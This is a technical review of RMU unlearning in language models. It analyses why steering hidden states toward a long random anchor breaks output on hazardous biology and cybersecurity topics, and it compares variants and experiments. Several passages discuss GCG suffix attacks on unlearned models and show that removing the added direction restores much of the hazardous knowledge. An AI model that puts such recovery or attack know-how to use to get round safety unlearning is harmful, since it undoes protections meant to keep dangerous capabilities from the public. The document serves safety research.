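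They use the same assumption to explain why RMU resists attacks like the one on Yi-34B. The attack, GCG, searches for a suffix by computing how the attacker's loss would change if each token changed. If the hidden states are at the anchor whatever the tokens are, the loss barely responds and the search has no signal to follow. This argument holds if the error is exactly zero, but it is less secure if the error is merely small, because a small quantity can still change steeply from one input to the next. A flat signal also doesn't prove that no effective suffix exists. A suffix that made the early layers treat the prompt as off-topic would bypass the steering, but a search that follows gradients from the anchor might never find it.

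### Proposition 3.3: a bound on dependence

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, connect the RMU loss to a statistical quantity without assuming any normal distribution. They begin by splitting the forget loss. Let z̄ be the average of all the forget-set hidden states in a training batch. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

(squared distance from z̄ to c·u) + (average squared distance from each state to z̄)

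The left-hand term moves the hidden states as a group to the anchor, and the right-hand term makes them all identical. Only the second effect is needed for constant output. If every token had the same hidden state, even one far from the anchor, the later layers would still produce identical logits for every prompt.

The split also shows why one measurement supports Dang and colleagues' assumption less than it seems to. They trained RMU versions of Zephyr-7B with several anchor lengths and found that, for c = 5 and c = 10, the cosine between u and the hidden states of forget texts peaked at 1.0. In their notation, a text's hidden state is the average over all its tokens, and averaging cancels much of what distinguishes one token from another. Suppose each token's state were the anchor plus a part of equal length in an unrelated direction. Each token would have a cosine of only 0.71 with u,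 but the average over 512 tokens would have a cosine of 0.999. The measurement therefore shows that the cloud points in the anchor's direction, but it is much weaker evidence that the cloud has collapsed.

Shkabrii and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC. For every pair of positions in the forget texts, it compares how similar the two hidden states are with whether the two positions have the same next token. HSIC is high when positions followed by the same token tend to have similar hidden states. With the similarity measures they use, it is zero only if the hidden states are statistically independent of the next tokens. Proposition 3.3 states that the RMU forget loss bounds HSIC from above. For the Gaussian similarity measure, which treats two states as alike if they are closer than a width σ, the bound comes to

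HSIC ≤ (p_max / σ²) × (average squared distance from the hidden states to c·u)

where p_max is the frequency of the most common next token in the batch.

The proof uses the fact that the Gaussian similarity of two hidden states is the inner product of their feature vectors. Grouping the positions by next token then turns HSIC into a sum over tokens, in which a token contributes only if the average feature vector at the positions before it differs from the average over all positions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most p_max times the average squared distance of the feature vectors from their mean. Replacing the mean with the anchor's feature vector cannot reduce that average, because the mean minimises it. Finally, the distance between two feature vectors is at most the distance between their hidden states divided by σ.

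If the forget loss is small enough, the hidden states contain almost no information about which token comes next in the forget texts. The feature vectors all have length 1, so HSIC can never exceed p_max, and the bound improves on that limit only once the average squared distance to the anchor falls below σ². Shkabrii and colleagues set σ² to half the median squared distance between two hidden states in the first batch. If commas made up 5% of the next tokens, HSIC could be at most 0.05 before any training, and at most 0.0005 once the average squared distance to the anchor had fallen to 1% of σ².

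Another theorem in their paper shows that low dependence limits memorisation. The model's next-token accuracy on the forget texts can exceed a blind-guessing baseline by at most a model-dependent factor times the square root of HSIC. The baseline is the accuracy of the same predictions against next tokens drawn at random from the forget texts. It is about 1% on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. For example, a model that always predicts a comma is right whenever a comma comes next, even though it doesn't use the context.

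Shkabrii and colleagues state the bound for hidden states in the final layer, while RMU in practice applies its loss at an early or middle layer. In the exact limit, this difference doesn't matter, because identical states remain identical through the later layers. Short of the limit, those layers might amplify small differences. The proposition holds for any u and c, so it still holds when the anchor is replaced by the point to which the later layers map it. The bound then carries over to the steered layer, multiplied by the square of the maximum factor by which the later layers can amplify a difference, which can't be determined from the training loss.

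The bound also applies in only one direction. A small RMU loss forces HSIC down, but HSIC can be small while the hidden states remain spread out and the RMU loss stays large. Shkabrii and colleagues make use of this in their own training method, PINT, and call collapse the most extreme way to reach independence. Their example is a model that should forget that a man's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. They argue that if every state reaches the anchor, the model must answer questions about both parents alike, perhaps with the same occupation or with nothing. In the exact limit, though, the model couldn't write even a wrong sentence such as "his father was a doctor". It would need different logits after "his", "father" and "was", but with all positions at the anchor it has the same logits after each.

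A model can write fluent text even when dependence is low. For example, a fluent answer that gives a false occupation has also lost the information about the true one. Proposition 3.3 therefore helps to explain why an RMU model can't reproduce the forget texts, but the breakdown of its sentences must come from the collapse or from something else about the anchor.

### Three candidate explanations

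The theory leaves three possible causes of the breakdown, which are easy to confuse because a standard RMU run can produce all of them at once.

**Lost context.** The hidden states no longer distinguish one token from another, so the later layers lack the information they need to build a sentence. This constant-state argument doesn't require a long anchor or an unusual direction. If every position had the hidden state that the original model computes for "the" in an ordinary sentence, the output would still be the same at every position.

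The information about each token survives in the residual stream, but the anchor is so long that, after normalisation, that information makes up only a few per cent of the input to the attention blocks and MLPs. The breakdown should be more severe when c is larger relative to the length of the surviving part.

The later layers learned to process the vectors that earlier layers normally produce, so a vector steered to a random direction is unfamiliar input. Their output may then be arbitrary, even if the information survives at a usable size. The original training did not teach them to turn such an input into either a sensible sentence or a loop.

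The most widely repeated account of RMU is compatible with both of the last two possibilities. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from 2024, describes an RMU model as flooding the residual stream with "junk" whenever the context is hazardous, which makes the text incoherent. The junk could do this by outweighing everything else in the stream or by being something the later layers can't process. The two possibilities also become the same when c is large. Since normalisation discards length, the later layers then receive nearly the same normalised vector whether c is 50 or 500, and that vector points in a direction that didn't occur in training.

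The three explanations do make different predictions about altered versions of RMU:

| Change to the procedure | Lost context | Excessive length | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short anchor in a random direction, fully reached | text still breaks | text stays fluent | text may break |
| A long anchor in a direction common in ordinary hidden states | text breaks only if the states collapse | text breaks | text mostly survives |
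| Removing the added direction after training | text stays broken | text recovers | text recovers |

These predictions hold only if everything else stays equal, which is hard to arrange. When the hidden states fully reach a short anchor, they also lose their contents. Fluent text in that case would be evidence against lost context as the cause of the breakdown, but broken text would not rule out unfamiliar input as the cause. A longer anchor makes the forget loss steeper at the start of training, so changing c can also change how far the states collapse. Even if removing the added direction restores fluent text, the model's knowledge may not fully return, because the trained matrices no longer add what they used to add to the residual stream.

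## Observations inside unlearned models

The constant-state derivation applies only if training brings every hidden state to the anchor, and real training runs may end with states still far from it. The closest look inside a trained RMU model is an informal 2024 study, in which two researchers spent a few days comparing the original Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. They reported the results in the research note that described RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk".

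### What the broken text looks like

One question was about Thumb mode, a compact instruction format for ARM processors, and its relevance to security work. The original model began with a sensible description of a 16-bit instruction set. The RMU model began "Some, such as as in U", produced a few more stray words, and was soon writing "The" and single letters between line breaks. On a question about an influenza drug, it wrote "The" twice and then only line breaks.

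According to the derivation, a converged model should repeat one token indefinitely, perhaps after a few changes as the text gets longer. The influenza answer is close to this. The Thumb answer fits less well because it goes through more than a dozen different words first. The two answers also start with different words, but this could happen even if both prompts had fully converged, because biology and cybersecurity have separate anchors. The difference therefore doesn't show that the wording of the question affected the output.

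Other models break down differently. The Yi-34B completion that opened "To make influenza A" repeats part of the phrase that the attack's suffix was optimised to elicit, so some information about the prompt must have reached the output. An ordinary prompt without such a suffix might not have the same effect. On the cybersecurity prompt, the attacked model produced mostly commas, colons and the letter A.

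A third sample comes from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that duahaulaplanh (2026) trained with RMU and analyzed in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*. Asked why modern strains of a tuberculosis bacterium differ from older ones, the RMU model replied with a numbered list that described the modern strains as more virulent, then less virulent, then more virulent again. Each line is grammatical and uses the question's own words. A model with every position at the anchor couldn't write such lines, so this one was not fully converged, at least on this prompt.

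Repetition is also common in small models that have never undergone unlearning. To build a classifier, duahaulaplanh had another language model label 2,000 Gemma-2-2B outputs as junk or not, and it labeled 1,598 as junk. Half the prompts were ordinary instructions, so at least 598 of the junk outputs were responses to prompts unrelated to hazardous topics. duahaulaplanh attributes the junk outputs to the model's size. A looping answer from Gemma-2-2B is therefore weaker evidence of an RMU effect than one from Zephyr-7B, which answered the same questions sensibly before RMU training.

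### Hidden states layer by layer

The two researchers ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and compared the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. The unlearned model's states differed sharply in direction from the original's on entering layer 8, where RMU's loss applies, but not on entering earlier layers. Their length also jumped at layer 8.

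Some of this pattern follows from the procedure. Layer 5 is the first trained layer, so the states entering it must be identical in the two models. Layers 5 and 6 could have started moving the state toward the anchor, but they seem to have contributed little. Most of the added vector apparently comes from the MLP in layer 7.

The hidden state's length and its cosine with the original state can't show whether the original contents are still there. Suppose the original state has length 1 and is at right angles to an added anchor vector of length 6.5. The sum has a length of about 6.6 and a cosine of only 0.15 with the original state, even though it contains the original state in full. If the anchor had replaced the original state, the length would be 6.5 and the cosine 0. The two cases would look much the same on a plot of either quantity.

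Dang and colleagues made a related measurement on their own RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They took the average hidden state of the forget texts at layer 7, added a fixed noise vector to it, and recorded how much the output of each later layer changed. Their measure, which they call noise sensitivity, is

‖output with noise − output without noise‖² / ‖output without noise‖²

In the original models tested, sensitivity fell gradually with depth. In the RMU model, it was lowest at layer 8, immediately after the steered layer. The excessive-length explanation predicts this, because a difference of a given size matters less when the hidden state is long. If layer 8 passed its input on unchanged, noise of length 1 would give a sensitivity of 1 for a state of length 1, but 0.024 for a state of length 6.5.

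The low value is weaker support than it seems, because the long vector stays in the residual stream and so appears in the denominator whatever layer 8 does with it. Much of the drop in sensitivity may therefore reflect the same increase in length that was already measured.

### The highest logit

Dang and colleagues also measured the model's output logits to test their hypothesis that RMU makes the model less confident. They gave all 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity to the original Zephyr-7B and to RMU versions with different anchor lengths. Each model generated 30 tokens per question by greedy decoding. At each step, the researchers recorded the highest logit in the vocabulary, which they call MaxLogit, for a total of 97,800 values per model.

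The original model's values were spread widely, while those of the RMU models formed a narrower, roughly bell-shaped distribution that peaked at a lower value. The researchers conclude that RMU models assign lower confidence to the tokens they generate.

The narrow spread is consistent with the hidden states having become more alike. If the final hidden state hardly changes from one position to the next, the logits hardly change either, so thirty blank lines in a row contribute thirty nearly equal values. The original model was writing sentences, in which some words are much easier to predict than others. The two distributions therefore come from different texts as well as different models.

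The lower peak is harder to interpret, because a low maximum logit does not necessarily mean a low probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them does not change the probabilities. Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the highest logit is 15 and all the others are 5, the top token has a probability of 0.41. If the highest logit falls to 10 and all the others fall to −5, that probability rises to 0.99.

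RMU could still lower confidence and MaxLogit together if some of the added vector remains in the residual stream after the last layer. The final normalisation divides by the length of the whole sum, so the rest of the sum shrinks and the logits move closer together. Multiplying all the logits in the first example by 0.8 would reduce the top token's probability from 0.41 to 0.09. But in the original Zephyr-7B, hidden states from about layer 11 onwards are already longer than 6.5, so an anchor of that length might make up only a small part of the final sum.

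The samples don't resolve the question either. A run of line breaks under greedy decoding shows that the line break had the highest logit at each step, but it doesn't show by how much. Measuring the probability of the top token, or its margin over the second, would answer the question directly.

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (May 2026), Hager, Zeng and Andrews report confidence figures for an RMU model, but the figures concern a classifier that reads a model's hidden states and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Training this classifier requires examples on which the model is unsure, and strong models are rarely unsure about easy questions. They therefore weaken a copy of the model on easy science questions, train the classifier on that copy, and apply it to the original.

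Hager and colleagues tried RMU as one way of weakening a copy of the model in a small pilot on Llama-3.2-3B, using 200 graduate-level and 200 school-level questions. The calibration error (the typical gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.230 without weakening and 0.172 with RMU. The ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones hardly changed, going from 0.687 to 0.679, where guessing gives 0.5. Gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget examples, cut the calibration error to 0.077, and they used it in their main experiments.

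In the pilot, RMU produced hidden states that were modestly useful for teaching a classifier about uncertainty, which gives some support to the idea that an RMU model's internal state resembles being unsure. The result doesn't show what probability such a model gives to a blank line after a question about a virus, and nobody in the pilot measured broken text.

### Removing the added direction

The evidence so far shows only a correlation between long hidden states and broken text, and the text might break down for another reason. The two researchers therefore ran a causal test on the released Zephyr-7B model. For each topic, they estimated the added direction as the average difference between the hidden states of the RMU model and the original on hazardous prompts. They then checked how the model behaved with both directions removed.

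The text became mostly coherent. On the Thumb question, the model now began sensibly by describing a compressed instruction encoding for ARM microcontrollers. On the influenza question, it wrote a fluent sentence saying there was no known answer, although the original model had given one. This assessment is based on a few printed examples, not a fluency score, but the text is clearly more coherent than a page of line breaks.

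Accuracy on WMDP also rose, recovering about 71% of the loss RMU had caused in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores Li and colleagues report for this model, accuracy would be roughly 54% in biology and roughly 35% in cybersecurity.

This is strong evidence that lost context is not the whole explanation, at least for this model. If the hidden states no longer differed between questions, removing a direction could not restore the differences. The information must still have been in the model, either alongside the added vector or at positions that RMU had not steered. The excessive-length and unfamiliar-input explanations both predict recovery, so the test can't distinguish between them.

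The evidence that the hidden states kept their contents comes mainly from the accuracy scores. Removing the direction made the hidden states similar to the original model's again in both angle and length, but this adds little, because a fully collapsed model would show the same similarity.

Suppose the original states have an average of length 1, at right angles to u, and RMU replaces every one of them with an anchor of length 6.5 along u. The estimated direction is then the anchor minus the old average. Removing the anchor's component along this direction leaves 0.98 times the old average plus a vector of length 0.15 along u. The result has a cosine of 0.99 with the old average. Every position would then have the same ordinary-looking state, of ordinary length, and the model would still give every question the same letter because it would no longer have the information needed to answer different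 questions correctly.

### The same test on Gemma-2-2B

The test on Gemma-2-2B gave similar results, although its standing is modest. duahaulaplanh, whose citation details give the name Nguyen Le, published it in March 2026 as a note on a personal website, based on an undergraduate thesis. It covers one small model. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Gemma-2-2B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
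| Original | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| RMU, added direction removed | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| RMU, random direction removed | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |
| RMU, direction from general harmful requests removed | 34.5 | 28.9 | 46.0 |

The "added direction" here is the average of the biology and cybersecurity directions, which overlap heavily in this model. The note reports recovery of 74.2% for biology and 65.8% for cybersecurity, although the accuracies in its table give 75.4% and 66.1%. The biology figure is close to Zephyr-7B's, and the cybersecurity figure is higher. But RMU had lowered this model's cybersecurity accuracy by only about eight points, so sampling error alone could shift that recovery percentage by ten points or more.

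Removing a random direction recovered almost no accuracy. This rules out the possibility that any interference with the hidden states restores accuracy, but this control is easy to pass because removing a random direction barely changes the model. Gemma-2-2B's hidden states have 2,304 coordinates, so a random direction typically accounts for well under a thousandth of a state's squared length.

The last row of the table is a tougher comparison. Its direction is the average difference between the two models' hidden states on general harmful requests, rather than requests about biology or hacking. Removing this direction recovered about 27% of the loss on both tests, so the size of the recovery depends on how well the direction estimates what RMU adds on those two topics.

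RMU lowered Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than six points, a side effect that Zephyr-7B mostly avoided. Removing the added direction restored about three-fifths of the loss. The steering evidently affected some ordinary questions too, so this RMU run was less precise than those of Li and colleagues.

duahaulaplanh also tried the test in reverse, by adding the direction to the original Gemma-2-2B. A classifier that predicts junk from the hidden states then gave higher scores. This suggests that the direction can cause the breakdown as well as accompany it, but the score comes from the hidden states and not from generated text. A vector can push a classifier toward "junk" without making the model write any.

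### Shallow and deep parts

The 2024 note calls the part of the effect that disappears with the added direction "shallow" unlearning and the rest "deep". duahaulaplanh puts the same split in the language of causal analysis, with three quantities:

- total effect = original accuracy − RMU accuracy
- indirect effect = accuracy with the added direction removed − RMU accuracy
- direct effect = total effect − indirect effect

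RMU lowered Gemma-2-2B's biology score by 33.2 points. Of that drop, 25.0 points were indirect, meaning that the effect passed through the added direction, and 8.2 were direct. The cybersecurity score fell by 8.2 points, of which 5.4 were indirect and 2.8 direct.

Only the indirect effect is measured, and the direct effect is the remainder. duahaulaplanh attributes this remainder to a diffuse change in the weights, but it would also include any error in the estimated direction, any part of the added vector that varies from token to token, and any damage done by the removal itself. A better estimate of what RMU adds could move percentage points from the deep part to the shallow part for the same model, so the percentages are best taken as a lower limit on how much of the effect is shallow.

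The 2024 note offers a hypothesis about the deep part. The neurons that now produce the long vector already responded to hazardous text before unlearning, and presumably did something useful on it. Training turned them toward the added direction, and removing that direction doesn't restore what they did before. The two researchers tested this in preliminary experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

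Under this hypothesis, the loss is permanent only if training also changed the neurons' outputs in directions other than u. Suppose a neuron used to add a vector w to the stream, and training changed it to w + k·u. Removing the component along u would leave w, minus any part of w that already pointed along u, so the old contribution would come back almost intact. The forget loss does encourage changes in other directions, because it penalises the old contents. So the deep part, if it is real, might come from RMU's partial success in removing the old contents and have little to do with the long vector.

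There is better evidence that RMU reuses what the model already knows about a topic. duahaulaplanh analyzed Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits hidden states into many features, each with a short label for what tends to activate it. In the original model, the features most closely linked to the added direction were generic, such as C++ memory management and statistical terms. In the RMU model, they included terms related to infectious diseases and to medical imaging.

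This would be expected of a method that relies mostly on distinctions the original network already made. However, feature labels are rough summaries, and medical imaging is fairly distantly related to biological weapons.

Some biology features stayed active after the removal. When duahaulaplanh also removed the strongest of these, accuracy rose by another 1.1 points in biology, 1.6 in cybersecurity and 0.7 on MMLU. These gains are about as large as the sampling error and aren't confined to biology, so they are weak evidence about where the deep part comes from.

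### Why the probes found so little

Most of the lost biology accuracy can return, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that linear probes identified the answers only slightly better than chance at every layer.

A probe can only find an answer the model has already computed. Adding the same long vector to every hidden state at the steered layer does not hide information from a linear probe, because the probe's constant term can cancel the vector. If that layer's output already encoded the correct option, a probe should find it nearly as easily as in the original model. But at layer 7 of 32, the model has probably not yet compared the question with the four options. The later layers still have to turn the representation of the question into an answer with their own weights.

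In an RMU model, the later layers receive the added vector along with the question and fail to work out the answer, so probes don't find it at any depth. Removing the added direction gives the same layers something closer to their normal input, and they can produce the answer again. These results are compatible because the probes test whether the answer is present in the hidden states, while the removal tests whether the model can still compute it.

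The probes also had little training data. Li and colleagues trained them on half of the questions for each topic and tested them on the other half, which left about 636 training questions for biology. A four-way linear probe on Zephyr-7B has more than 16,000 weights, so it can fit its training questions perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones. A score near chance might mean that the answer is absent, or that a few hundred examples weren't enough to locate it.

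Some of the recovered accuracy could likewise come from the model regaining the ability to match answers with letters, in which case RMU had never affected the underlying knowledge.

### What RMU was meant to withstand

One of RMU's developers replied to the 2024 note and welcomed the test, but pointed out that their paper mostly dealt with a different attacker, a customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's own service. The company applies unlearning after the fine-tuning and before anyone can use the result. The customer sees the model's output but can't alter its hidden states. Li and colleagues make the same assumption when they explain why they score the model on its answers.

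The two sides therefore disagree less than the words "shallow" and "robust" suggest. For someone who can only send prompts, a model that breaks down whenever the topic comes up may be about as unhelpful as one that has forgotten the topic. Someone with the weights could still use most of the biology knowledge in Zephyr-7B, and later training can also bring lost knowledge back.

The same developer was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a sturdier kind of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better description. A later method of that name extends RMU to a wider range of harms. One of the note's researchers answered that refusal works like a classifier in front of an intact capability, whereas unlearning and circuit breaking try to interfere with the capability itself. The evidence from Zephyr-7B and Gemma-2-2B suggests that RMU does some of each. Features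 that detect the topic trigger a vector that disrupts the later layers, but those layers keep much of what is needed to answer.

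## Comparisons of the anchor: its direction and its length

Much of RMU's effect passes through the added direction, but it is still unclear which property of the anchor does the damage. Researchers can change the anchor's direction, u, or its length, c. The earliest such comparison produced RMU itself. Li and colleagues attributed CUT's success to longer hidden states and replaced its direction, which was meant to represent a novice in the subject, with a random one.

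If a random direction works as well as a meaningful one, the anchor's direction doesn't need to be meaningful to lower a multiple-choice score. This doesn't show that direction is irrelevant, because other directions might work better or worse, and two directions that give the same score might still produce different text. RMU also draws its random direction from a limited range of directions.

### The geometry of u

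The cosines below are arithmetic from the rule for drawing u, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and don't come from a paper. The coordinates of the draw average 1/2 and their squares average 1/3, so in a wide model

cosine of u with the all-ones direction ≈ (1/2) / √(1/3) ≈ 0.87

cosine of two independent draws ≈ (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/3) = 0.75

In the all-ones direction, all coordinates are equal. A cosine of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees, and with 4,096 coordinates the angle between a random draw and the all-ones direction is rarely more than one degree from that. If positive and negative coordinates were equally likely, two independent directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, positive or negative.

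Repeating RMU with ten random seeds therefore tests ten directions at the same angle to a single line. Agreement among the ten runs would be weak evidence about directions at other angles to that line.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm treat such an anchor differently. LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate, which removes the all-ones part. That part accounts for three-quarters of the anchor's squared length, so an anchor of length 6.5 shrinks to 3.25, and what remains of two independent anchors is almost at right angles. LayerNorm then rescales the vector, so in practice the subtraction changes the relative sizes of the vector's parts. A token-specific part of length 0.5 whose coordinates average zero would make up about 15% of the normalised vector instead of 7.7%. Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-34B and Gemma-2-2B all use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average, so their later layers receive the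 whole anchor, including the large part that any two anchors share.

In Gemma-2-2B, duahaulaplanh estimated the added direction separately from biology and cybersecurity prompts and found cosines above 0.8 between the two estimates at many layers. The note interprets this overlap as a sign that the model relies on one shared mechanism for both topics. But if the two topics had separate anchors, as in the released code, drawing them at random would by itself give a cosine of 0.75.

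The method of estimation could supply the rest. Suppose the two sets of prompts had the same average hidden state before unlearning, half as long as the anchor and at right angles to both anchors. If training replaced those states with the anchors, each estimated direction would be an anchor minus that common average, and the cosine between the two would be

(0.75 + 0.5²) / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.80

The note describes a single fixed u. If both topics had the same anchor, a cosine near 1 at the steered layer would be unsurprising. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of a learned, shared mechanism, whether the topics have the same anchor or independent ones. Subtracting the average coordinate from both directions before comparing them would help to distinguish these cases, because it removes most of the similarity between independent anchors but none between identical ones.

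One result fits two overlapping directions better than a single one. Removing the biology direction alone restored about three-quarters of the lost biology accuracy but only about a third of the lost cybersecurity accuracy. At a cosine of 0.8, removing one direction leaves 60% of the other's length in place. (The reverse removal was less selective: the cybersecurity direction alone restored more than two-thirds of the biology loss.)

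### Length at a fixed layer

Dang and colleagues varied c on Zephyr-7B. As c grew, the hidden states of forget texts at layer 7 aligned more closely with u, and accuracy on WMDP fell faster and further. MMLU accuracy also dropped significantly at the larger values. For c = 6.5 at layer 7, they report accuracies of 28.8% on both WMDP tests and 56.8% on MMLU. MMLU accuracy had fallen by only 1.3 points at that setting, so the larger losses presumably begin with longer anchors.

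There can't be a universal threshold, though, since c = 300 cost Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B only one or two points on MMLU.

Dang and colleagues offer a derivation for the rise in alignment. They replace the later layers by a linear approximation J, write h for the average hidden state of the forget texts, and look for the c that minimises the difference between J·(c·u) and J·h. Leaving out the small error term, the answer is

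c = (length of J·h / length of J·u) × cosine of J·u and J·h

From this they infer that a larger c goes with closer alignment. The formula doesn't show this, because it holds h and u fixed and gives the anchor length that would change the later layers' output least. In the experiment the researcher chooses c, and that choice doesn't change the angle between u and a fixed h.

Simple geometry predicts the same trend without J. Suppose the original state has length 1 and is at right angles to u, and training only adds c·u to it. The cosine between the sum and u is then c/√(c² + 1), which is 0.71 for c = 1, 0.89 for c = 2, 0.98 for c = 5 and 0.995 for c = 10. The measured trend shows that the added part grew longer than the rest, as the excessive-length explanation requires. Like other measurements of angle, it can't show whether the original contents survived.

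The drop in MMLU has a confounder. Dang and colleagues list α = 1200 for their experiments, so a larger c also shifts the balance between the two losses. In the three-dimensional example, the optimal change that affected all text alike was 1/1201 of the distance to the anchor, so doubling that distance doubles the drift on ordinary text. Part of the damage to general knowledge may come from this weaker protection rather than from the length of the vector on hazardous topics. An experiment that raised α along with c could separate the two effects.

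None of this establishes how the text changes with c. Dang and colleagues didn't score the writing in the answers they generated for their logit measurements, though those answers could show whether the text breaks down gradually or all at once.

### Adding the vector to each token's own state

Changing c within RMU leaves one problem untouched: the target is a single point, so a longer anchor and a more complete collapse tend to arrive together. An offset target avoids this. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, define a variant called Random Steering Vector, or RSV, whose target for token t is

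M_frozen(t) + c·ε

where ε is a random unit vector drawn from a normal distribution, so its coordinates have both signs. With RSV, the forget loss reaches zero when every token keeps its own hidden state and gains the same long vector, not when all tokens become identical. The information about the prompt is then still present in full, and a linear map could recover it by subtracting c·ε.

Published descriptions are sometimes unclear about this difference. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU itself as using an offset from the frozen state, although the released code uses the fixed anchor.

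*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for a target of the same form. With a random vector as the offset, average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6% for Zephyr-7B and from 55.7% to 25.5% for Mistral-7B, almost exactly chance in both cases. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Zephyr-7B and by 6.0 for Mistral-7B.

A training target that preserves the context can lower accuracy as much as one that destroys it. This is a problem for lost context as a general explanation of the accuracy loss, but it isn't direct evidence about standard RMU, whose loss does reward collapse. The argument also depends on how close the trained states came to their target. In a separate run on Zephyr-7B, the cosine between the original and unlearned hidden states on WMDP was 0.11. If training reached the target and the offset was at right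 angles to the original state, the offset was about nine times as long as that state, because 1/√(1 + 9²) ≈ 0.11. A complete collapse would also give a low cosine, but the offset loss penalises the removal of old contents, so nothing in training encourages collapse.

That run was part of a test of whether the direction must stay fixed. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random vector at every update, the model hardly changed. Its WMDP score was 53.1%, and the cosine similarity between its states and the original ones was 0.98. They attribute this to the updates cancelling one another. The same conclusion follows from the loss, because the average of a series of targets minimizes the squared distance to them, and offsets that point equally in all directions average to zero.

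RMU's own u would probably behave differently under this test. Its coordinates are never negative, so the average of many draws points along the all-ones direction and has 87% of the length of a single draw. Redrawing u at every update would therefore still push forget states toward a long, fixed vector. None of these papers reports trying this, but it would be an easy way to check how much of the effect comes from the part that all RMU anchors share.

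### Signs and coordinates

Chen and colleagues change the anchor in another way. Their method, SRMU, pushes some coordinates of the hidden state harder than others. For each coordinate it compares the average activation on forget text, f, with the average on retain text, r, and computes

importance = log(1 + f/r)

with a tiny constant added to r to avoid division by zero. It divides all the importances by the largest one. The target for each coordinate is then c × (+1 or −1) × importance, with the sign chosen at random once.

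The weighting is only mildly selective. A coordinate four times as active on forget text as on retain text has an importance of log 5, or 1.61. One that is equally active on both has an importance of log 2, or 0.69, so it still receives a push 43% as strong.

On Zephyr-7B with WikiText as the retain set, SRMU scored 27.2% on WMDP and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 28.4% and 56.9% for RMU. Tuning or chance could produce gaps this small. SRMU's advantage was clearer when the retain texts came from the same fields as the forget texts. It lowered WMDP to 37.7%, while RMU lowered it only to 44.8%, and MMLU was about 52% for both.

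Chen and colleagues' tests of the separate components are more directly relevant to direction. All figures are percentages for Zephyr-7B with WikiText as the retain set.

| Target for forget text | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 58.5 |
| SRMU, random signs | 27.2 | 57.1 |
| Coordinates drawn from 0 to 1 instead of signs | 27.6 | 56.7 |
| No importance weights | 25.0 | 51.7 |
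| All signs positive | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| All signs negative | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Zero vector | 53.9 | 58.4 |

Flipping the sign of a coordinate doesn't change a vector's length, so for a given c and given weights, the all-positive and all-negative targets are as long as a target with random signs. Yet the two same-sign targets reduced MMLU accuracy to roughly chance, so the model could no longer answer ordinary questions either. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only length matters. However, Chen and colleagues don't state whether they chose c separately for each variant, and they report one figure per variant with no measure of spread between runs.

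The vector with coordinates between 0 and 1 did almost no harm to MMLU, although before weighting it is only 30 degrees from the all-positive one. With the same c, it would also be only 58% as long. The all-positive vector's greater harm could therefore come from its extra length or from the 30-degree difference in direction. Removing the importance weights also lengthens the target, because no weight exceeds 1, so the loss of MMLU accuracy in the row without them may have little to do with which coordinates the weights favoured.

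Chen and colleagues conclude that SRMU needs both the weights and the random signs. Their results only partly support this, because replacing the signs with numbers between 0 and 1 changed both scores by less than half a point.

The zero-vector row is the closest comparison here to an anchor with no length, and it produced hardly any forgetting. If every forget state had reached zero at the steered layer, the later layers would have had no information about the prompt, so training must have stopped well short of its target. That is plausible because ordinary hidden states at layer 7 start fairly close to zero, so the forget loss is small. Partial progress would also achieve little. If training halves a hidden state without changing its direction, RMSNorm restores its length before the next attention block, whereas a push toward a long anchor changes the normalised vector from the start.

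### Concept vectors

A direction can also carry meaning, as CUT's was supposed to. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues replace the random offset with a concept vector. To build one for truthfulness, they took questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and trained a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones using the original model's hidden states at the steered layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, became the vector λ. The target for token t is

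M_frozen(t) + c·λ

They used half of the open-ended questions for the classifier and the other half for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which gives the word overlap between the model's free answers and reference answers (ROUGE-1, on a scale of 0 to 100).

| Model and offset | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one correct option | TruthfulQA, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
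| Zephyr-7B, original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 | 47.7 |
| truthfulness vector | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 | 38.7 |
| random vector | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 | 39.9 |
| truthfulness vector | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 | 54.1 |

The truthfulness vector lowered WMDP scores about as much as the random vector did, and it also raised TruthfulQA scores, including the multiple-choice scores, which the random vector barely changed. The other TruthfulQA scores are weaker evidence, because word overlap with reference answers is a crude measure of truth and a classifier trained on TruthfulQA may pick up the benchmark's phrasing.

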